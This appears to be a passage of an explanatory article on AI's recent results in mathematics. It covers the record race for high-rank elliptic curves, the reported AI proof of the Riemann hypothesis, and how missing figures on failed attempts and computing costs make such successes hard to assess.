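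Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that if proofs no longer guarantee understanding, mathematicians should get academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", as they have for proving open problems. Producing such explanations would also be a useful test for AI, though no program could grade them as reliably as Lean checks a proof.

The medallists are mainly concerned with what people understand. That is a different question from whether models reason, because a proof that nobody can follow may still result from thousands of sound deductions.

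### The race for elliptic curves

Rapid progress on one kind of question may not bring progress on a related one. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for solutions where x and y are whole numbers or fractions. For y² = x³ − 2, one such solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Repeating constructions of this kind produces all the others, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and most curves have rank 0 or 1.

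Mathematicians had searched for curves of high rank for years before Claude broke the record in days, as Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. On 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, announced that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) lists 32 starting points, and anyone with a computer can put them into the equation and confirm that they are independent.

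Quanta Magazine reported the race in November under a headline about AI's current limits. AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 in a few months, but they used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. No one knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Another record wouldn't settle this, because a search can find curves of higher rank but can't prove that there is no limit. The race shows the strength of fast search within a framework that a person devised. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit on AI, since the quasi-Riemann proof shows that models can do more than search for examples.

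### Missing failures and costs

A success rate can't be calculated from a list of successes without the number of attempts. OpenAI's 377 results would be 75% of 500 attempts but less than 1% of 50,000. Companies also choose which contests to enter and which scores to announce. Khaitan and colleagues fixed their list of open problems before the model tried them, and reported nine successes in 87. Their result is less impressive but easier to interpret, although it covers one model in one field and not the internal systems that produced the most famous proofs.

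Information about costs is just as incomplete. The millions of dollars spent on Navier–Stokes suggest a very large search, but the total doesn't show how much went to failed approaches. Quanta Magazine's account of the Riemann proof gives no figure for computing. Outsiders could not repeat the work to find out because the Claude model was unreleased at the time.

The division of labour is also hard to measure. Alpöge's guidance may have saved Claude from thousands of dead ends, or a later model might have needed only a simple prompt. Nobody has reported a comparison in which the same model worked on the problem with and without him. The Clay Mathematics Institute has a practical version of this difficulty. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules of the $1 million prize date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award it, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What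 does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

Even the published successes have been checked to different degrees. The Riemann proof passed every test on Buzzard's list, but when he wrote the list on 12 November, nobody had yet run the last two tests on many of OpenAI's October results.
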